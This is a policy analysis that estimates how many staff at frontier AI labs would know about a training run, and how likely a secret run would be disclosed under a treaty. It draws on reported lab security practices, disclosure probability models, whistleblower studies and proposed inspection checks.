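RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, about how to protect model weights. They disagreed about how many people at a lab should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the trouble. The disagreement suggests that far more people than that had access at some labs in 2024. RAND's solution was to let more people use the weights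 through software that makes copying difficult.

Since then, labs have described safeguards for their weights but don't seem to have published how many people can read the weights. That number would be little help in estimating how many people know about a run. If the invented lab of 5,000 people let only 30 of them copy its weights, 1,000 could still know that the run existed and how large it was.

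Methods are harder to protect, because a good idea may fit in one equation or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing to match a lab's results. The researchers treat compartmentalisation as the main defence, because methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

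The existence of a run is even harder to keep secret than its weights or methods. Someone can reveal it in a sentence, and many people learn of it through their normal work without seeing either.

| Developer | Reported measure | Date | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only cleared staff may work on or discuss a project | 2024–2025 | Methods, and to some extent existence |
| OpenAI | Internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection | 2025 | Weights |
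| Anthropic | Staff learn a method only if they need it | 2023 | Methods |
| Anthropic | Access to weights takes two keys | 2023 | Weights |
| Meta | The top model-building unit works behind special badge access | 2025 | Methods |
| Google DeepMind | Researchers face limits on what they publish | 2025 | Methods, from outsiders |
| xAI | Staff limit contact with a partner company | 2026 | Legal separation of the two companies |

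### Project clearance at OpenAI

The account of o1 comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources close to OpenAI. OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped this up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI also vetted staff more strictly.

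OpenAI limited who knew about sensitive projects through a system it called "tenting". Before working on such a project, an employee had to be "read in", or formally admitted to the group that knew about it. The Decoder reports that the team building o1, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access. The rule applied even in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

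An insider quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that staff had "everything or nothing" under the first version of OpenAI's system, which the company later loosened. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* goes further than the other reports, describing even senior staff as walled off from one another. But all these outlets retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence, and some of the stronger wording may be their own.

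Tenting probably kept a method secret more than a training run. The main advance in o1 came in post-training, where reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length before answering. An employee outside the tent might therefore have known all about OpenAI's latest pretraining run without knowing about Strawberry. Tenting also failed to hide the project's existence, as the press reported the code name in July 2024, two months before o1 came out.

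Tenting also would not have stopped the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which any customer with an account can collect without an insider's help.

OpenAI lists insider threats among the risks to its models, alongside physical security and supply chains, in a 2025 description of security for its government partnerships. It is unclear how widely OpenAI still uses tenting. The company has not said whether the internal models that can read its source code and Slack messages also have access to tented projects.

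### Need-to-know at Anthropic

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company told staff about a given "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know about it. Compute multipliers are techniques that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as adding chips. Under this policy, a fairly large number of people could leak one multiplier, but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence agencies and resistance cells work.

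Suppose a model depends on ten multipliers and 100 people work on them. If everyone knows all ten, any of the 100 could leak the whole recipe, but if each person knows only one, a single leak reveals just a tenth of it. All 100 may still know that the lab is training a large model, so dividing the knowledge this way barely reduces the number of people who know about the project.

Amodei said that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret would certainly have both a leaker and a spy. Anthropic was much smaller than that in 2023 and is now more than five times as large, so it has more reason to limit what each employee knows. It may do so quite differently today, because the measures he described were only a few months old at the time.

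He also mentioned a two-key system for access to the weights, but conceded that a government would succeed in stealing them if it made that its top priority. These precautions were meant to make an attack cost more than training a similar model.

Anthropic is secretive about its methods, but its leaders still talk to staff about the company's plans. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei spends a third or more of his time on company culture, which includes speaking candidly to all employees about where Anthropic is heading. An employee can hear that a new model is coming without learning how the company will train it. Anthropic also told the public when it postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026.

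### A separate space at Meta

In summer 2025, Meta staff had to pass two layers of security and carry badges with special privileges to enter the company's new AI lab, according to Huang in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. TBD Lab, the unit that builds the largest models, had about 50 members that September (Fortune, 2025). It sat beside Mark Zuckerberg's office in the middle of Meta's headquarters.

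Tan (2025), in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the group away from the company's bureaucracy. Secrecy may therefore not have been the main reason for separating it. A small team that sits together and skips meetings can work faster whether or not its work is secret.

The arrangement made it harder for Meta employees without the right badge to overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard. Meta didn't keep the unit itself secret. Its finance chief discussed it in public, and in September 2025 the company let a reporter walk through. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a couple of dozen researchers, along with whiteboards that might have held plans for the next model, though the reporter couldn't decipher them.

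Meta had little reason to guard the weights of its earlier Llama models, because it released them for anyone to download. RAND points out that securing a lab's own copies has no value once the weights are public. A lab that stops releasing its models needs tighter controls on weights, even if it trains them the same way.

### What is known about Google DeepMind and xAI

There is better public evidence about what information leaves Google DeepMind than about what circulates inside it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had become more restrictive about publishing research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* quotes an unnamed researcher who called being unable to publish a "career killer", and for some it was a reason to leave. Google DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Limits on publication keep methods from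 competitors but do not stop colleagues inside the lab from reading the paper.

Google began with an unusually open culture. According to Fortune (2019), employees could read nearly all internal documents, including brainstorming notes, and an engineer on Search could borrow code from Maps. It is unclear how much of that openness applies to work on Gemini. No public report seems to describe limits on which Google DeepMind staff can read Gemini's code, though a lab in its position very likely has some.

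A criminal case gives a rough idea of how much one Google employee could once access. Between May 2022 and April 2023, software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 confidential documents about the infrastructure Google uses to train and run large models. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that, according to the US Department of Justice, he used access the company had authorised. The thefts were a serious failure to protect methods, but they mostly predate Google DeepMind, which Google formed in April 2023, and Google has had years to respond.

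There is even less information about internal limits at xAI, and it concerns accidents and legal matters. In May 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a technical employee had exposed a key that gave outsiders access to private xAI models, some of which appeared to have been further trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. One employee's key evidently gave access to several unreleased models, but the leak doesn't show how many colleagues had similar keys.

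Because of competition law, xAI told its staff in 2026 to limit contact with employees of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, while regulators reviewed a possible deal between the two. The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* reports that xAI engineers could still share data and code for a model the companies were training together, but nothing else. Some people at Cursor therefore still knew about the training project.

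xAI may have had few people to keep secrets from in the first place. Its pretraining team shrank to fewer than five, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises reporting by The Information. That is the only public figure for the team and is far below those for the other labs. It followed a series of departures, so it may not reflect how many people xAI uses when it has a large run under way. The same article shows how an awkward practice can get out even at a lab that small: the press learned that xAI had spent months training its coding models on answers from Anthropic's Claude.

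### What secrecy costs a lab

Insiders told the Financial Times that OpenAI staff solve problems more slowly when they can't talk to one another. Maginative reports that some found the o1 restrictions almost impossible to work with, and SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made collaboration harder and slowed development. These are impressions from a few unnamed people, and nobody has published a measurement of the delay. OpenAI still finished o1 under these rules, so the slowdown was tolerable.

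Secrecy probably hurts debugging most, though this is reasoning rather than a documented finding. When engineers voted on what was causing errors in the GPT-4.5 run, the correct explanation got the fewest votes, and a smaller group might never have thought of it. A small group also has fewer people to prevent or repair a mistake. At xAI, one employee accidentally deleted critical training data, which delayed the company by two to three weeks, although there is no sign that secrecy was to blame.

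Restricting who knows about a project probably also leads to duplicated work, though this is again an inference. A team that can't see another team's results may spend weeks of computing time on an idea the other team has already found to fail. Experiments and other development work take most of a lab's R&D computing, so the waste could be considerable. Google's early openness reduced duplication, because engineers who could read another team's code didn't have to write it again.

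The best evidence of suspicion among excluded colleagues comes from Meta. Tan describes an "us-versus-them mentality" between the new AI team and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. The team's separate, glass-walled space may have contributed, but so may the newcomers' enormous pay and their closeness to the chief executive. It is hard to say how much of the resentment came from the separate space.

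Researchers compete for chips even when no project is secret. Google's AI researchers have to queue for its computing because it has become so valuable to outside customers, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products get more resources than those doing research. Secrecy could make such conflicts worse, because a manager who can't say where the chips have gone can't easily convince a frustrated team that there is a good reason. Such a team tends to ask questions, which can make it harder to keep a run secret.

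The burden of protecting a lab's methods rises steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first two are close to standard industry practice and add little work. The top two could require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a company might need government help to achieve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods at those levels to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, because the secrets are in conversations and documents rather than on a few machines.

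Stronger security could also leave fewer employees able to report treaty violations. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs give staff access to their most advanced internal models according to need, possibly with security clearances. That would reduce theft and misuse, but fewer employees would see what the lab has built. To compensate, they propose oversight bodies inside each company and disclosure of a model's capabilities and safety measures to cleared staff and government agencies. An inspector couldn't conclude from restricted access alone that a lab was breaking the rules, since a well-run lab worried about spies would have much the same restrictions.

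### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual example of a large workforce keeping a vast secret. Some AI leaders think about it too. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he showed some of his research notes to almost nobody, partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept early ideas about nuclear chain reactions secret.

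The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. Together they would have been less than 1% of the peak workforce. This journalist's guess is probably too low. Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, learned in introductory lectures in 1943 that they were there to build an atomic bomb, and the laboratory employed thousands of people by the end of the war. Even if 3,000 people had known, they would have been little more than 2% of the peak workforce.

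Those percentages are about who knew the project's purpose. Tens of thousands of workers at the factories in Tennessee and Washington State could see that the project was enormous but couldn't tell what it was for, because nobody had built an atomic bomb before and few people outside physics had reason to imagine one. Employees of an AI lab already know what their company makes. If they see 20,000 chips busy for three months, a new model is one of the first explanations they will think of, and the size of the run is what they would be asked to report under a treaty.

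The wartime government also had powers that no commercial lab has. The army built fenced towns for many workers, and officials read residents' mail at Los Alamos. Newspapers agreed to a censorship code that covered atomic research, and anyone who talked could face prosecution under the Espionage Act. Most people also believed they were helping to win a war. AI lab employees live in ordinary cities, talk to journalists and often move to a direct competitor. A government that ran its own AI project could restore some of those wartime conditions, so the comparison fits a state programme better than it fits any of the five developers.

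Even with these advantages, the secret leaked to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb's design before the first test in July 1945, and at least two other people at the laboratory also passed on information. Most of the factory workers learned what they had been making when they heard the news about Hiroshima.

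## How much of a lab could be kept unaware

In a lab the size of Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, about 70% of the staff might be unaware of the size of an ordinary frontier run. Restricting access to the project could plausibly raise that share to between 90% and 96%, and giving the work to a small separate group could raise it to 99%. Even then, about 50 people would know, and any of them could report the run. These percentages are based on assumptions, because no lab has published how many of its employees know about a run.

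### The calculation

The unaware share compares K, the people who know roughly how large a run is, with N, the lab's total staff:

unaware share = 1 − K/N

K = core run team + informed contributors + managers + people who learn incidentally

Each person counts once in K, so a manager who helps supervise the run is counted only in the core team. "Managers" here also includes the executives, finance staff and lawyers who deal with the run.

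K and N have to come from the same date, because labs grow quickly. Anthropic's training team of just over 40 people was about 8% of the company in May 2024. Dividing 40 by the company's 5,300 employees in September 2026 gives 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

No source gives K for September 2026, so the groups below are assumptions. The core teams follow the estimates for single runs, which date from 2024 and 2025. The number of contributors to the ordinary run falls within the estimated range of 100 to 600. The other entries are guesses.

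| Case | Core run team | Informed contributors | Managers | Learn incidentally | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 120 | 380 | 200 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Restricted project, loose rules | 100 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Restricted project, strict rules | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| Small separate group | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Ordinarily, the lab doesn't try to hide the run. Even then, K could be well below 1,500, because many employees who hear about a run never learn its size.

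In a restricted project, the lab trains a new frontier model on its usual clusters but admits only named people, as OpenAI did for o1. It still needs a full core team and people to allocate the chips, so it would struggle to get K much below 200. The figure of 500 allows for a lab that admits anyone who might be useful and tolerates some gossip.

The small separate group reproduces an older model with the lab's existing software. Twenty people run the training, and about 30 others know about it because they provide code, chips or money, give the orders, or found out by accident.

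At a lab with 5,300 employees, the people who know make up 0.9% of staff if there are 50 of them, 3.8% if there are 200, 9.4% if there are 500 and 28.3% if there are 1,500. The next table gives the unaware share at each lab for the same four values of K.

| Lab, total staff and date | K = 50 | K = 200 | K = 500 | K = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5,300 (September 2026) | 99.1% | 96.2% | 90.6% | 71.7% |
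| OpenAI, 4,500 (March 2026) | 98.9% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI, 8,000 (plan for end of 2026) | 99.4% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Google DeepMind, 6,000 (2025) | 99.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Meta's AI division, 3,000 (October 2025) | 98.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| xAI, 3,000 (LinkedIn, August 2025) | 98.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

Using the same K for every lab makes the labs easy to compare, but it is unrealistic on the right-hand side of the table. Probably fewer than half of xAI's staff would know the size of a run, because many are data annotators. The totals for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are at least about a year old, so they suit a run from 2025 better than a current one.

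Uncertainty about N affects the unaware share much less than uncertainty about K does. If 200 people know, the unaware share is between 93% and 98% at every lab in the table. At Anthropic alone, the share falls from 99% with the smallest K to 72% with the largest.

### Why the share can mislead

Suppose 200 of a lab's 5,300 employees know about a run, and the lab then hires 2,000 salespeople who never hear of it. The share of employees who are unaware of the run rises from 96.2% to 97.3%, but the secret is no safer, because the same 200 people can still reveal it.

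Anthropic's growth would have had the same effect on a larger scale. If 200 people had known about a run at the end of 2024, when the company had about 940 employees, 79% of employees would have been unaware of it. If 200 people knew about a run today, 96% would be unaware, although the number of potential witnesses would be the same.

The risk of disclosure depends on how many people know and who they are. Two hundred researchers who believe in the project and own valuable shares in the company are a smaller risk than 200 people who include a finance manager with a grudge and a technician about to join a rival. Neither K nor the unaware share reflects that difference.

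### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model turns K into a chance of disclosure. Let p be the chance that one person who knows will reveal the run within a year. Each person then stays silent with a chance of 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, the chance that all K people stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, which gives:

chance of at least one disclosure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^K

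Nobody has measured p for AI labs. The value of 0.5% a year, or one person in 200, is only an illustration. For a period other than a year, the exponent is K times the number of years.

| K | Chance of disclosure in a year | Chance in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 6% |
| 200 | 63% | 22% |
| 500 | 92% | 47% |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 85% |

The three-month column is closer to the length of a pretraining run. A later disclosure could still lead to penalties but would come too late to stop the training. Three months is too short for the core team, though, because some of its members also know about the run during preparation, which can take a year.

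The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people in a lab hear the same explanations from the same leaders. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the leaders have convinced everyone that the run has approval, so nobody sees anything to report, and a 50% chance that people have doubts and each has a 1% chance of speaking within the year. The average p is still 0.5%, but with 200 people the chance of a disclosure falls from 63% to 43%. With 1,500 people or more, it still cannot exceed 50%, because half the time everyone is convinced and nobody speaks.

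People are also not equally willing to speak, but accounting for this barely changes the chance of a disclosure. If 190 people would never speak and ten others each have a 10% chance of speaking, the average is again 0.5%, and the chance of a disclosure is 65% instead of 63%. But leaders who could identify those ten and keep them out would remove the whole risk while shrinking the group by only 5%. A lab that restricts a project would probably choose loyal people, so p is likely to fall along with K.

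A disclosure also has to reach someone who acts on it. If officials wrongly dismissed half of all reports, the chance that 200 people would produce a report that led to action within a year would fall from 63% to 39%. Officials may also have many reports to sort. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. Most of the other tips were probably unhelpful, but a true report about an AI lab could easily be overlooked among that many.

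### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to estimate p has nothing to do with AI. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long claims such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret if they were true. Grimes assumed that conspirators try to hide what they are doing, that a leak by any of them exposes the secret, and that leaks happen at random, whether by accident or on purpose. With K for the number of conspirators and t for the number of years, the model is:

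L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^K

L is the chance that the secret has come out by time t. The expression for φ is the simple model's chance of at least one leak in a year, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare, but they differ in a large group because a probability cannot exceed 1, while an average number of leaks can. With p at 0.5%, Grimes's version gives a 20% chance of exposure in the first year for 50 people, close to the simple model's 22%. For 1,500 people it gives only 63%, while the simple model gives over 99.9%.

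To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected internet users' data; Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was unreliable forensic work at the FBI, exposed by Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in its laboratory.

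| Basis for p | People counted | Years until exposure | p per year | Disclosure in a year, K = 200 | Disclosure in a year, K = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 4.8% | 31% |
| Illustrative value | – | – | 0.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns apply each p to the simple model. Using the lowest p, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and about 1,250 people could do so for ten. A training run takes months, so on the same figures, one that 1,500 people knew about would almost certainly finish in secret. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, which may be true of a hoax that has to last for decades.

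However, Grimes chose the numbers to favour the conspirators, so the lowest p is a lower bound, not a best guess. The 30,000 people in the NSA case are the agency's entire staff, and Grimes accepts that far fewer probably knew about PRISM. Counting them all is the same mistake as using N in place of K. In the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 specialists did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises p from 0.0245% to 0.44% a year, close to the illustrative value of 0.5%. This supports 0.5% only weakly, since Whitehurst exposed problems well beyond hair analysis, but it shows that p can change eighteenfold depending on who counts as knowing.

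Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives the most detailed critique. One objection is that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to believing that all toupees look bad because nobody notices the good ones. Leaving out secrets that were kept pushes p up, but counting whole institutions pushes it down, and nobody knows which error is larger.

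Hagen also argues that one leak may not be enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns. Little happened until Snowden provided documents. Peter Buxtun of the Public Health Service tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before the press took it up. An AI lab employee who knows the size of a training run but has no proof could also be ignored.

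Hagen discusses a critique by the philosopher M. Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed the three secrets had not taken part in the conspiracies. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions and were well placed to find out. This is a reason to count people at an AI lab who learn about a run incidentally, and to count contractors separately, since Snowden was a contractor.

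Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the model's formula for groups that grow or shrink over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the corrected model to supposed plots behind the pandemic, again using the lowest p. If all 52,765 employees of 20 public health bodies had been hiding a hoax, the chance of exposure would have reached 50% after 171 weeks. The later paper still treats leaks as independent and relies on the same three cases, so it adds no new evidence about p.

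### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker's March 2026 study of 30 well-known whistleblowers has better evidence about who speaks and why. They chose the whistleblowers at random from lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most cases, filling in up to 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where information was missing, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means the answer was yes in 57% of cases and unknown in another 10%.

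Nearly all the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Beri and Baker suggest that executives are common in the sample because they have the most access to information. In a lab, that would make the managers in K especially important. A secret run's organisers can more easily do without junior staff than without the manager who allocates the chips.

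At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, usually alongside others. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. The most common deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on a report. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered it.

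If moral motives are as important in AI labs, p depends heavily on what employees think of the run. A treaty that most of them supported could raise p well above today's level. Leaders who persuaded staff that a run was legal could bring p close to zero.

But a report might come too late to stop a run. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a run can be over in three months. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, which could warn the people hiding a secret run. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

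The study cannot supply p, because calculating it would also require the number who knew and stayed silent:

p = people who disclosed ÷ (people who knew × average years they knew)

If the 30 whistleblowers came from groups with a combined 6,000 person-years of knowledge, p would be 0.5% a year. If the total were 600,000 person-years, p would be 0.005%, but the sample would look the same. Beri and Baker recorded the size of each organisation (the median was about 38,000 employees) but not how many employees knew. They also took notes on colleagues who kept quiet, but found the notes too sparse and imprecise to publish.

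### The case that a large run would come out

Training a new frontier model takes so many people that somebody would probably disclose a secret run even if each person were very unlikely to. Baker and colleagues counted 287 OpenAI names in the credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 names in those for Google's Gemini models. If everyone on the lists had known about a secret run, and each person had a 0.5% chance of disclosing it within a year, the chance of at least one disclosure in that year would have been 76% for GPT-4 and 99.8% for Gemini. With a 0.05% chance per person, it would still have been 47% for Gemini.

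Technical monitoring would force a violator to involve more people, because someone would have to find flaws in the monitoring devices, tamper with chips or change a chip's design. A person with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees of a chip company would normally know about a changed design, because several of them have to approve it. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and said that the few best groups know one another. Inspectors could give most of these researchers a way to report that a violator had approached them.

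The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. A witness, such as an electrician at a secret site, could therefore report the chips without knowing they were used for training.

Researchers would also probably leave written evidence because, as Scher points out, they benefit from recording their ideas and experiments. And the AI industry is small and sociable, so if 100 well-known pretraining specialists stopped discussing their work, their friends at other labs would probably ask why.

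### The case that hiding a run is getting easier

A violator does not need a normal frontier team. Baker and colleagues accept that a lab might choose a small group, vet and watch its members closely, and find that all of them are loyal enough to lie. AI agents make such a group more practical. If ten people knew, with p at 0.5%, the chance of a disclosure would be 5% in a year and 0.3% in three weeks, which is roughly how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach the draft treaty's limit.

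Scher goes further, arguing that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but computing power may be all it needs once AI systems are good enough at research. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers.

A smaller run has fewer witnesses and is also harder to detect by satellite. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, which needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment, unless somebody is hiding it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

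AI agents could also become a source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart propose that AI systems used to develop algorithms or chips keep logs that a trusted verifier can read. A violator could have these safeguards removed, but whoever removed them would become another potential witness.

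A ban would also change who was willing to take part. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The people who still joined a secret project would presumably be more committed than today's lab staff, which would lower p. But the organisers would have to find them, and everyone who turned down an invitation would know about the project and have no loyalty to it.

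Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different runs. A lab would find it very hard to hide a new frontier model for a year if several hundred people knew about it and thought it was wrong. A dozen people reproducing an older model on 1,000 chips could well finish before anyone reported them.

### Checks that use staff numbers

Several proposed checks try to learn what employees know without waiting for one to come forward.

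Scher and Thiergart propose that countries let international inspectors interview people who work on AI development, in neutral places and with guarantees of privacy and safety. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Baker and colleagues add that employees may reveal information without intending to, because a group that has agreed to lie may struggle to keep its answers consistent.

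An employee who asked to see an inspector would attract attention. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that labs regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control, and that every visit last the same amount of time. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee an interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors. The official's presence could frighten a witness into silence if that country's government was behind the run.

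The share of staff who are unaware of the run matters when inspectors choose people at random. If they interviewed 50 of a lab's 5,300 employees, the chance of including at least one who knew about the run would be about 38% if 50 employees knew, 85% if 200 knew and 99% if 500 knew. Hiring 2,000 salespeople would lower the 85% figure to 75%, because unaware staff dilute the sample even if they do nothing to keep the secret. Inspectors could avoid this by selecting only researchers, engineers and people who manage chips or budgets. To learn about the run, they would still need someone who knew to tell the truth or lie badly. Lie detectors would not solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

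A lab could try to hide a team from inspectors by leaving its members off the staff list or sending other people in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at publications and social media to see who works there, testing whether people have the knowledge their role requires, and checking whether the lab reports a normal number of employees for each role. A lab that reported five pretraining engineers while training a new frontier model would need to explain why the number was so low. The impostors could also report the deception.

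This check can reveal only a large gap. Public figures for pretraining groups range from fewer than five people to 200, and AI agents may change the normal size within months. Total headcount is even less useful. Profile data may have overestimated Anthropic's staff by 15%, or about 600 people, in mid-2026, while the separate group has only 50. Checking named individuals is more promising, because a well-known specialist with no visible job is easier to notice than a slightly low total.

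Scher proposes that high-risk organisations regularly submit statements that no banned research is under way or planned, signed by five or more employees from different divisions. The proposal is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher calls the idea cheap to implement but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The proposal was designed for research bans, but a lab could sign the same kind of statement about training runs.

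Its main weakness is that honest people can sign a false statement without knowing it is false. If a lab with 5,300 employees chose five at random, the chance that none of them knew about the run would be 95% if K were 50, 82% if K were 200, and 19% if K were 1,500. A lab that chose the signatories itself could make sure that none of them knew.

The statement would be stronger evidence if inspectors chose the signatories by job. They could require signatures from the head of pretraining, the manager who allocates chips, the finance chief, the lawyer who reports to regulators and the person who runs the main data centre. At least one of the five would almost certainly know about a frontier-scale run, so to hide one the lab would need someone to lie and risk prosecution. All five might still be unaware of a small run at a secret site.
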